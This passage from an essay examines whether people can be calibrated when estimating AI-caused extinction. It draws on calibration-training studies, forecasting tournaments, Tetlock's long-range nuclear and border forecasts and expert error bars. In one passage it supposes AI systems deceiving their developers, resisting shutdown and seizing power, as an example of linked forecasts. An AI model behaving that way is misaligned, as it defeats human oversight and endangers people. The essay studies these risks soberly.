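None of this shows that people will be overconfident about extinction. The two conditions are about skill, and someone with no skill can still be calibrated by admitting it. But Kahneman and Klein also give a reason to expect that people won't admit it. People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from experience or from a crude shortcut. Their confidence often depends on how consistent their information is rather than how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make them very sure.

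Kahneman experienced this himself as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, when he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell how they would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. A detailed account can be very coherent whether it explains how AI would destroy humanity or why it never could. If people judge such accounts by their coherence, they will probably be too confident in whichever one they find convincing, and they will have no statistics to correct them.

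### What people learn from calibration training

If people were poorly calibrated only because they lacked feedback, a course could provide it, and they could then apply what they had learned to questions that give no feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested this by giving participants 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with comprehensive feedback after each session. Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

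Koriat and colleagues give figures for 12 of the trained participants. On questions about as hard as those in their own study, overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0. They thought such a fast gain suggested that participants had simply learned to change the size of the numbers they reported. Somebody who learns that their 90% answers are right 80% of the time can start writing 80% straight away. Learning to tell which of those answers are wrong would presumably take longer, with progress continuing over many sessions.

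The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Some of the failures were on tasks that had the same answer format but different subject matter. Koriat and colleagues took this as a sign that difficulty translating doubts into numbers isn't the whole problem. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that about a third of all participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. A rule such as "take off a few points" would have made those people's estimates worse on those tasks.

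The rule can fail when the subject changes. Suppose a trainee is 80% sure on average on the practice questions but right 74% of the time, so she learns to subtract six points. She then moves to a subject she knows better, where she would have said 80% and been right 84% of the time. She now says 74%, so following the rule has increased her error from four points to ten.

Something like this seems to have happened to the 70 Canadian intelligence analysts in Kelly and Mandel's experiment, who took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course had them practise on general-knowledge questions, with feedback, and taught them ways to test their confidence. In one test, people imagine choosing between two bets that pay $1,000, one on their answer being right and the other on a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. Anyone who prefers the wheel should lower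 their confidence. The analysts also learned to assume that their answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of questions about the populations of large cities. In one task, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. They were badly overconfident, as only about 56% of the ranges from both tests combined contained it, but the course reduced this overconfidence a great deal. In the other task, they judged statements true or false and said how sure they were. They got 80% of these right before the course and were already underconfident, and the underconfidence was greater afterwards. The analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely than the others to improve on the other.

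Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course mainly made people less confident rather than better at knowing when to be confident. They point out that the teaching materials spent far more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice. If the researchers had tested only the ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success.

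More recent results raise doubts about whether feedback alone improves calibration, even on the task people are practising. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*, ran two experiments with 610 and 871 participants. Participants judged which of two urban areas had more people and said how sure they were. One group got no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether they had been right, and after each block what share they had got right. A third group also received a score for each answer, based on a version of the log score adapted to be easier to understand, and learned after each block how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

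These participants got faster and clearer feedback than almost any forecaster gets in real life. Martin and Mandel note that successful training methods usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced trainer, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Participants who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated overall, but didn't improve more than others. People seem to need to use feedback deliberately, or have someone make them do so.

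Someone who takes a calibration course and then estimates the chance of AI-caused extinction will probably give a less extreme number than before. This would happen whether or not the original number was too extreme, so the change is evidence about what the course teaches. Geologists can train on old wells whose records show which ones produced oil, but nobody can put together a similar set of practice questions for extinction.

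### How much the missing feedback matters

People in an ordinary quiz experiment don't learn how they are doing between questions. The findings of overconfidence therefore come largely from people without feedback, while the findings of good calibration come mostly from people with plenty of it. The lack of feedback is a weak reason to dismiss the quiz results here, because estimates of AI-caused extinction lack it too. It is a better reason to doubt that a good record on other questions carries over to these estimates, including the record of superforecasters, which comes from questions that resolved fairly soon.

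That suggests people who lack feedback are probably overconfident, but researchers have sometimes got the direction of a bias wrong when they applied it to a new setting. In a standard experiment of the 1960s, researchers filled one bag with 70 red and 30 blue poker chips and another with 30 red and 70 blue. They picked a bag at random and drew chips from it, putting each one back. If they drew eight red chips and four blue ones, the odds that they had the mostly red bag were (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Participants tended to give estimates much closer to their starting point of 50%. Psychologists called this conservatism, and some drew conclusions from it about real decisions.

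In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results* (1973), Winkler and Murphy argued that conservatism might come from the artificial setting. Each draw from the bag was independent, whereas real pieces of evidence often repeat each other. People used to discounting repeated evidence might discount the chips as well. When experimenters made the task more like real life, conservatism often shrank or disappeared. Making real forecasts more extreme to correct for conservatism could therefore have made them worse.

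This explanation fits Kahneman and Klein's point about repetitive evidence. If people discount all evidence by about the same amount, they will be too cautious when each item is new and too confident when most items are repeats. Public debate about AI extinction is probably repetitive, because many writers on each side restate a few arguments. Someone who has read 20 essays with the same conclusion may feel much surer than someone who has read two, without having much more evidence. This is reason to suspect overconfidence on both sides, though nobody has measured it.

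There is also a mathematical reason for caution in interpreting a poor calibration record. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that a person who learns every previous outcome before making the next judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a person judging a set of events they regard as interchangeable should expect good calibration only if they also think the events are independent.

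Suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Someone who must predict 100 tosses without seeing any of them should give heads a 50% chance every time. The result will be 100 heads or none, so their calibration will look terrible even though they made no mistake. If they see the first toss, they can predict the rest with certainty.

Beliefs about AI may be connected in a similar way. Someone's forecasts about whether AI systems will deceive their developers, resist being shut down and eventually seize power may all depend on one view about how such systems work. Without feedback, those forecasts would mostly be right or wrong together, and a run of failures would not prove that the person had been unreasonable. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspected that the earlier findings of overconfidence were sound, but they thought that training people to be calibrated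 might be misplaced.

The lack of feedback is therefore some reason to expect overconfidence in a large group of extinction estimates, because overconfidence is the more common error among people who can't check their answers. It is a much weaker reason to change any one person's estimate, since some people, like the intelligence analysts, would need the opposite correction. The lack of feedback is also a reason to doubt moderate estimates as well as extreme ones, because a person who says 10% has had no more feedback, and has no better record on the question, than a person who says 99%.

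## Twenty-five-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation, borders and nuclear war

Estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 means forecasting most of a century ahead, but people have rarely made and then checked probability forecasts even 25 years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project on political experts, and he and three colleagues scored them once 2022 arrived. The forecasts covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, which borders would change, and whether anybody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear war question is probably the closest match to extinction among the long-range questions that anyone has scored.

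### A few months ahead

Political forecasters do well over short periods. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of forecasts by the winning team's 2,860 recruits. They made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. The average question stayed open for 114 days. On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure they had picked the right outcome, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

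Overconfidence of about two points is small compared with the 8.6 points in the 1977 quiz experiment, even though the tournament's questions were hard, which usually makes overconfidence worse. The forecasters got regular scores, but practice doesn't seem to explain their calibration, because they were well calibrated from the start and those with three years of experience did no better than those with one. An hour of training did help, and the benefit lasted the whole year. Among people working alone, those with training were overconfident by 2.0 points and those without it by 4.3.

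Even these forecasters did badly when they were certain. They gave an outcome a probability of 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those forecasts came true, compared with 90% of their 95% forecasts. Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them early, with most of a question's time still to run, as is the case for every estimate of extinction by 2100.

The tournament also provides little evidence about small probabilities. IARPA wanted questions with uncertain outcomes, so it avoided events it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. The original superforecasters got their name in this tournament, and superforecasters later put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 0.4% in the XPT. The tournament scores hardly show whether superforecasters can distinguish a 0.4% chance from a 4% chance months ahead.

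Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare disasters, and his co-authors have accused the superforecasting researchers of claiming to assess extreme risks with sports-like tournaments. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) deny that the researchers ever claimed this. If they are right, someone who cites tournament scores to support a 0.4% estimate is using them for something the researchers never meant them to measure.

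Skill does persist within tournaments. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared the accuracy of 326 people in a later IARPA tournament on the first 94 questions to resolve with their accuracy on the next 94. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on how accuracy was measured. Once 20 questions had resolved, a person's record predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence and thinking style did. But each season lasted only six to eight months, so this is evidence that skill carries over from one set of short-range political questions to another.

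Accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, at a rate that seems to depend on the forecaster. Luke Muehlhauser, in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes unpublished results from the first tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at giving the right answer a probability above 50%. Superforecasters were substantially better than chance at 375 days, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks these results are compatible with a fairly slow decline over longer periods, but they are also compatible with a fast one, since none of the forecasts were made much more than a year ahead.

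Tetlock's earlier work is less encouraging. According to Moore and colleagues, political experts in the large project he published in 2005 were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 when they forecast long-term outcomes in their own fields, usually three to five years ahead. People who forecast short-term outcomes outside their fields were overconfident by only about three points.

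### Why long-range records are scarce

Muehlhauser found that past forecasts of ten years or more provide very little evidence about how accurate such forecasts tend to be. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000, and the researchers who tried to score it had to guess because their sources lacked figures for that year.

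For calibration, the worst gap is that forecasters hardly ever said how sure they were. Muehlhauser also found few forecasts he could compare with a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, so he could not tell whether the forecasters had done anything difficult. Most of them had no plan to check their answers, so they had little reason to try hard. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts to avoid some of these problems, but advised people not to draw major conclusions from it.

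As a result, people who argue about long-range forecasting mostly trade anecdotes. One side lists predictions that look prescient and the other lists embarrassing failures, but neither says how many other forecasts those forecasters made.

### Bombs and borders

Tetlock's forecasts avoid most of these problems because he asked for probabilities on fairly exact questions (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). In 1988, 13 people judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. They gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list. They also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as a change in the border between Russia and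 Ukraine. They worked at about one country a minute.

People counted as proliferation experts if they said they had worked or written on the subject. Four people qualified in 1988 and 11 in 1997. A similar question in 1997 identified nine border experts. By 2022, three of the candidate countries had become declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea after its first test in 2006. Borders had changed in nine of the 40 cases the border questions covered.

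The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The "always 0%" columns show the score for predicting that nothing would ever change.

| Years ahead | Proliferation: experts | Others | Always 0% | Borders: experts | Others | Always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
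| All | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.15 |

The experts were clearly better at forecasting proliferation. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. The experts' advantage was mostly in discrimination, or telling these two sets of countries apart. Both groups of forecasters were well calibrated, and their stated probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by only about five points. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), compared hits with false alarms at every possible cut-off, and the proliferation experts were ahead throughout at all three horizons.

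On borders, the other forecasters scored slightly better than the experts, but the gap was small enough to be chance. A commentary on the study, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), suggests that proliferation is so technical that a well-informed outsider will almost always miss something important. Tetlock and colleagues similarly explain the difference by suggesting that the engineering needed for a bomb rests on better-understood principles than the politics of secession does. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and they had expected experts to do better on both subjects.

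Forecasting error also grew faster on borders, by roughly 0.005 Brier points a year compared with 0.002 on proliferation. Tetlock's group fitted curves to these scores and extended them. In these projections, border forecasters do no better than always saying 50% once the horizon passes 50 years, while proliferation experts still do better than that at 100 years. Setting the projections aside would concede little to sceptics, because they are based on only three horizons. Always saying 50% is also a very poor strategy for rare events, since it scores 0.25, whereas always saying 0% scored 0.12 on proliferation over 25 years.

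The study has other serious limits, which Tetlock's group acknowledges. They chose subjects where change is slow but not unheard of, and they admit that they biased the study by asking easy questions about a calm period of history. The experts' success on proliferation is based on 15 people and three countries, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. The statistical tests compare 126 pairs of scores, but these pairs reuse the same few events at several time horizons, so they provide much less evidence than 126 separate events would.

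### Errors in opposite directions

Forecasters overestimated proliferation by two points on average, and by six at 25 years. They underestimated border changes by two points on average, and by three at 25 years.

Most of the proliferation and border forecasts were low, so moving them all towards 50% would have brought the average border forecast closer to the truth and taken the average proliferation forecast further from it. Everyone who judged borders in 1997 also judged proliferation, using the same scale and horizons. If the right correction can change direction between two subjects in world politics, nobody can infer the correction for AI extinction estimates from either.

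Tetlock's group had expected experts to exaggerate dangers that made their own work seem important. The proliferation experts did overestimate, but by less than the others (four points compared with six at 25 years), and the border experts underestimated about as much as everyone else. These results don't support a general rule that experts exaggerate dangers in which they have a professional interest, though the groups are too small to refute it. People sometimes cite this kind of bias to dismiss AI safety researchers' estimates.

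The scale may have produced some of the error. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten points, and Tetlock told them to write zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the judgments were zeros. If those answers had averaged 2% instead, the overall average would have been 1.3 points higher, which would remove more than half of the underestimate on borders and worsen the overestimate on proliferation. The zeros also make good calibration easier to achieve, because most of the listed countries were never likely to build a bomb. And the scale could not distinguish a 4% chance from a one-in-a-million chance, though many people's estimates of AI extinction differ within that range.

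### The nuclear war question

In 1997, Tetlock also asked the 34 forecasters how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Nobody had used one since 1945, so the forecasters had few past cases on which to base an estimate. The 50- and 100-year answers remain open until 2047 and 2097.

The table shows the average answers. The last two columns are calculated from each group's 10-year answer, assuming the risk stays the same every year. If the 10-year risk is f, the risk over n decades is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

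| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Others | Experts, constant risk | Others, constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% | 12% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% | 23% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% | 40% | 75% |

The experts had the better record on proliferation, so someone deciding which forecasters to trust would probably choose them. That choice matters a lot over ten years, where the experts' estimate of the probability of nuclear war is less than half that of the others, but hardly at all over a century. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who the skilled forecasters are cannot reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097.

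The agreement at 100 years is less reassuring than it looks. The experts' averages rise roughly as a constant risk would, while the others' rise far too slowly to fit one. The others may have expected the danger to fade, or they may have made the common mistake of not adding up the risk over time. On the proliferation and border questions, most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later figures too little, and the proliferation experts came closest to compounding correctly. If the others made the same mistake about war, their higher starting estimates happened to offset it at 100 years. The calculation is rough because it uses averages of rounded answers.

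The 100-year answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points within each group, so people in the same group differed from each other far more than the two groups' averages did.

They differed mainly in their view of nuclear deterrence, which Tetlock had asked each person to rate from 1 (extremely fragile) to 9 (extremely robust). People who thought it robust gave lower chances of war, with a correlation of −0.55 at 10 years, −0.68 at 25, −0.72 at 50 and −0.77 at 100. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in forecasts associated with the rating, rises from about 30% at 10 years to about 59% at 100. The further ahead people looked, the more their forecasts reflected a general view of how the world works. The rating and the forecast may partly measure the same belief.

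Expertise made little difference to the average view of deterrence, which the proliferation experts rated at 4.8 and the others at 4.7. People's forecasts of proliferation were also almost unrelated to their forecasts of war, although both concern nuclear weapons. Estimates of AI extinction may likewise depend on a general view, for instance about whether capable AI systems would tend to seek power. A forecaster's good record on nearby questions, such as how fast the systems will improve, would then be weak evidence that their general view is right.

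### If the war had come

Forecasters who saw deterrence as robust scored better on nuclear war over the 10- and 25-year periods. But no war happened, so everyone who gave a low probability scored well, whatever their reasons. The scores therefore don't show that these forecasters understood deterrence better.

Twenty-five years without nuclear war are also weak evidence about whose forecast was closer to the true risk, just as years of survival are weak evidence for one estimate of extinction risk over another. That outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely if the experts' average forecast of 11% was right as it was if the others' average of 18% was right. Tetlock's group points out that the true risk could even have been 5% a year and the world was lucky. At that rate, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war is about 28%.

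To see how much the experts' good scores depended on this one outcome, Tetlock's group rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had occurred. The scores below combine the 10- and 25-year forecasts.

| | Log score: experts | Others | Brier score: experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (what happened) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 3.21 | 2.63 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
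| War between 2007 and 2022 | 1.45 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

If either war had happened, the experts would have had the worse record. The penalty is smaller for a later war because the 10-year forecasts would still have come out well. The log scores also understate the penalty, because Tetlock's group treated every answer of 0% as 1% to avoid infinite scores.

Under the log score, peace gave the experts a lead of 0.12, while an early war would have put them 0.58 behind. Ignoring the possibility of a later war, they could expect to come out ahead if the true chance of an early war was below about 17%. Many people would say it was, and the experts' low figure may well have been the better one. But this argument depends on an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, which the forecasters' record was supposed to help provide.

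When Tetlock's group rescored the proliferation forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, the experts' lead grew slightly. Experts lose their lead when an event happens that they had considered less likely than everyone else did. Tetlock's group calls this a logical truth that no further study could overturn, and recommends using the log score for forecasts of catastrophes.

### Records that only survivors can read

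If somebody had used a nuclear weapon in 2003, people would very probably still have been around to score the forecasts, but nobody would be left to do so after human extinction. Any record of extinction forecasts that people can read therefore comes from a world where extinction hasn't happened.

Imagine 1,000 worlds that each face a 10% risk of extinction this century. In each world, one forecaster correctly says 10% and another says 1%. About 100 worlds are destroyed and 900 survive.

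| Forecast | Log score in each surviving world | Average log score over all 1,000 worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.470 |

The forecaster who said 10% scores better across all possible worlds but worse in every world where anyone survives to check. A longer record doesn't help, because if the survivors face the same risk for another century, the forecaster who says 1% will again score better wherever anyone is left to calculate the scores. This problem is separate from the bad incentives that arise when nobody can collect a penalty after extinction, because it would remain even if both forecasters were completely honest.

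The statistics paper *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the reverse problem. When people examine forecasts only after an extreme event, such as a financial crisis or an earthquake, even calibrated forecasters seem to have underestimated the danger. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate, since nobody will look at their false alarms. Grouping forecasts by their stated probability and then checking all the outcomes avoids this bias. This is impossible for extinction, because nobody would be left to record the outcome that would count against low estimates.

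A good score is only weak support for a low estimate, though the estimate may still be right. Someone who says 0.01% will score well in every world where humanity survives, whether or not their reasons are good.

The bias could also inflate the general reputations of forecasters who ignore disasters, as one person in the LessWrong dialogue suspected. Tetlock's group suggests that top forecasters may have adapted to ordinary events and be more vulnerable to rare, enormous ones. Ignoring disasters probably helped forecasters little in IARPA's tournament, because the agency left out very unlikely events. This makes it less likely that the superforecasters won by ignoring disasters, but it also means that their scores are no evidence that they judge disasters well.

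## Expert estimates of scientific quantities

Scientists' error bars are a closer comparison than quiz answers, because quizzes mostly test memory, whereas people who estimate the chance of AI-caused extinction usually argue for their number. A physicist who measures the speed of light also estimates how far off the result could be by thinking about the instruments and the theory. Better measurements later show how far off it was. Population and energy projections can be checked against later outcomes in a similar way. Some researchers rely on carry-over when they score experts on questions with known answers and use the scores to decide whom to trust on a question that nobody can answer yet.

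### Surprises in the physical constants

An error bar has to cover both random and systematic error. Random error makes repeated measurements differ, so physicists can calculate its size from the spread. Systematic error pushes every measurement the same way, as when a thermometer always reads half a degree too high, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal it. Physicists have to think of possible causes and judge how large an error each could produce.

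In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) point out that estimating the uncertainty of a physical measurement unavoidably involves subjective judgment. They examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. They considered this comparable to the overconfidence that psychologists find in experiments.

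The surprise index is the share of new results that differ from the old value by more than 2.3 times the standard deviation reported by the old source. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the reported uncertainties are right, the index should be about 2%. In laboratory studies, when people give ranges that they think have a 98% chance of containing the true value, 20–45% of the true values typically fall outside those ranges.

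One example is the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. In 1963 the recommended value of its inverse was 137.0388, with a standard deviation of 0.0006. The 1969 value was 137.03602, which was lower by 0.00278, or 4.6 of the 1963 standard deviations, so it was a surprise. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a miss at least that large is less than 1 in 200,000. Between 1969 and 1973, the recommended value of the proton's magnetic moment moved by 3.8 of its 1969 standard deviations.

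Researchers do this for many constants and calculate the share that are surprises, called the surprise rate. If an old handbook lists 20 constants and four of the new values are surprises, the surprise rate is 20%. If the error bars were right and the constants independent, the chance of four or more surprises would be well under 1 in 1,000. The constants aren't fully independent, because physicists calculate some from others, so one bad measurement can produce several surprises.

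The two real surprises had a similar cause. The physicists who compiled the recommended values had to choose between conflicting measurements, and in both 1963 and 1969 they threw out the wrong ones. Their standard deviations described the data they kept and didn't allow for the chance that they had chosen wrongly.

Surprise rates alone can't show what share of the error comes from overlooked systematic effects. They allow a rough estimate if we assume that the reported uncertainty is right for every source of error the physicists considered, and that the overlooked errors are independent of those. If the true spread of errors is k times the reported spread, the overlooked errors account for 1 − 1/k² of the variance, which is three quarters when k is 2 and eight ninths when k is 3.

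Particle physicists claim a discovery only if the result would have less than about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing without new physics. *Not Normal* (2016), an analysis of reported uncertainties across many scientific quantities, attributes this rule to bitter experience with discoveries that other experiments failed to confirm. It also finds that outliers are more common than the reported uncertainties imply. Physicists expect to be wrong more often than once in a million discoveries, because they know that the calculation assumes there is no undiscovered mistake in the experiment. Someone who uses a model of how AI will develop to calculate a 0.01% or 99.99% chance of extinction is likewise assuming that the model has no undiscovered mistake.

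Agreement among experts doesn't remove the problem. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 km/s below today's accepted value. Henrion and Fischhoff also found that the reported uncertainties for one quantity, the ratio between two versions of the ohm (the unit of electrical resistance), were too large for the scatter of the results. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* explains that experimenters knew this ratio should be one, and that their results had only about a 1 in 200 chance of clustering so closely around one by luck. They had probably steered their work towards the answer they expected. People who estimate extinction risk may agree partly for the same reason if they know what their colleagues think.

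### Population and energy projections

The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter extended this work from constants to forecasts. In *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, he and Daniel Kammen found that the normal distribution greatly understated the chance of large errors in past projections of energy demand and population growth, as it had for the constants.

In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), Shlyakhter used past errors to calculate how much to widen the uncertainty ranges of new estimates. In his model, the true uncertainty can exceed the stated uncertainty by a factor that varies from case to case, and u measures how much that factor varies. When u is 0, the stated uncertainty is right and errors follow the bell curve. When u is 1 or more, the chance of an error larger than x stated standard deviations is about e^(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)), for x of at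 least 3. From past errors, he estimated u to be about 1 for physical constants and about 3 for population models and forecasts of US energy supply and demand. The table shows what those values imply.

| Error larger than | Stated uncertainty is right | Physical constants (u = 1) | Population and energy (u = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.3% | 10% | 33% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 2% | 16% |

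By this formula, a range that contains 98% of outcomes has to extend about 5 stated standard deviations each way for physical constants, and more than 10 for population and energy, instead of 2.3. The population and energy figures are probably less exact than those for constants. Forecasters often publish low, middle and high cases without saying how likely the outcome is to fall between the low and high ones, so whoever scores the forecasts has to decide what probability the range represents.

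These records resemble extinction estimates more than quizzes do, because they come from professionals who reasoned from models and had time to check their work. The professionals were still overconfident, which is evidence that overconfidence doesn't come only from half-remembered facts. But they were estimating ranges for quantities, and people tend to be especially overconfident with ranges, as Kelly and Mandel's intelligence analysts were.

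The results apply most directly to extinction estimates that come from the far end of a range. For example, a forecaster might think AI could destroy humanity only if it improves much faster than expected, and put the necessary speed 3.7 standard deviations above their best guess. Under a normal distribution, the probability of reaching that speed is about 0.01%. If the forecaster's errors behave like errors in estimates of the physical constants, it is closer to 3%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of extinction because only unexpectedly slow improvement would prevent it would come down to about 97%. Estimates reached in other ways would need a different calculation.

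Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, write that their method works in any field with a history of forecasting. Extinction has no such history, so anyone who wants to widen an extinction estimate this way has to borrow u, the measure of overconfidence, from another field. Experts were overconfident in all the fields studied, but u was three times as large for energy and population as for physical constants.

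### Cooke's classical model

Governments often need estimates that existing data can't supply, such as how far a radioactive plume would spread. They can ask experts, but the experts disagree. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues developed a way of weighting the experts' answers, which he called the classical model.

1. The researchers write the target questions, which they really want answered, and roughly ten test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the researchers know them or will soon.
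2. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. They think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third.
3. Each expert gets a calibration score and an information score from the test questions. Their weight is the product of the two.
4. The researchers combine the experts' answers to the target questions using these weights.

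The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The expert's three numbers for each question divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If p is the expected share for an interval, s is the share that actually fell there and N is the number of test questions, the researchers calculate 2N Σ s ln(s/p) over the four intervals and look up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom to find the p-value. The example below uses two invented experts who each answered ten test questions.

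| | Below the 5% mark | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% mark | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0018 |

Expert A's 90% ranges contained eight of the ten true values, while Expert B's contained four. Their scores differ by a factor of more than 400.

The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with the full spread of answers from the panel. It changes much more slowly than the calibration score. Suppose Expert B's ranges are half as wide as Expert A's, and B has an information score of 1.15 while A has 0.55. Multiplying each expert's information score by their calibration score gives 0.002 for B and 0.46 for A, so A gets 99.5% of the weight. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that this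 is deliberate, and that high information can't make up for poor accuracy. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight at all, and the researchers set that cut-off where the combined answers score best on the test questions.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015. Organisations such as the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the studies, which had panels of 4 to 21 experts. On average (the geometric mean), the best expert's calibration score was 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate, even though they were specialists answering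 questions about their own fields.

Cooke's way of scoring experts also depends on what counts as a good forecaster. In an example from his *Response to discussants* (2008), two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives the same spread of probabilities, from 5% to 95%, but it never rains when he says less than 50% and always rains when he says more. The second forecaster does better on the version of the Brier score used earlier (0.08 against 0.17). Cooke calls him wildly inaccurate statistically, and uses the example to show that people can do well on such scores even when their probabilities don't match the frequencies. But someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should clearly listen to the second forecaster. A panel that weights people by calibration can give little weight to a person with excellent discrimination.

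The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the target questions. A panel estimating a distant outcome depends completely on this carry-over of skill.

### Testing the assumption

Researchers use expert panels because the answers to the target questions are unavailable, and Colson and Cooke note that these answers rarely become available later. Researchers therefore can rarely use them to check whether the weights helped. Instead, they set aside some test questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and compare how well the weighted panel and an equally weighted panel do on the questions they set aside.

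Robert Clemen raised the issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) and also questioned whether the method gives experts an incentive to report their beliefs honestly. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which would happen by luck about a fifth of the time.

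Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80%, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the panel's estimate is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel's estimate for heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the tail that was removed. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so the weights always shift towards the expert who gave the removed result the lower probability.

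This is a flaw in Clemen's test, though the coin example doesn't show how much it affected his 14 studies. Cooke instead split the test questions into halves and used each half to predict the other. He did this for 13 studies that had enough questions, and performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by luck at 0.0012. The binomial formula gives 0.0047, which is still small, but the two halves of a study share the same experts, so the comparisons aren't independent. Some of the wins also mean little. In a study of soil, both ways of weighting had calibration scores of 0.001 or less, and performance weights won because their ranges were slightly narrower.

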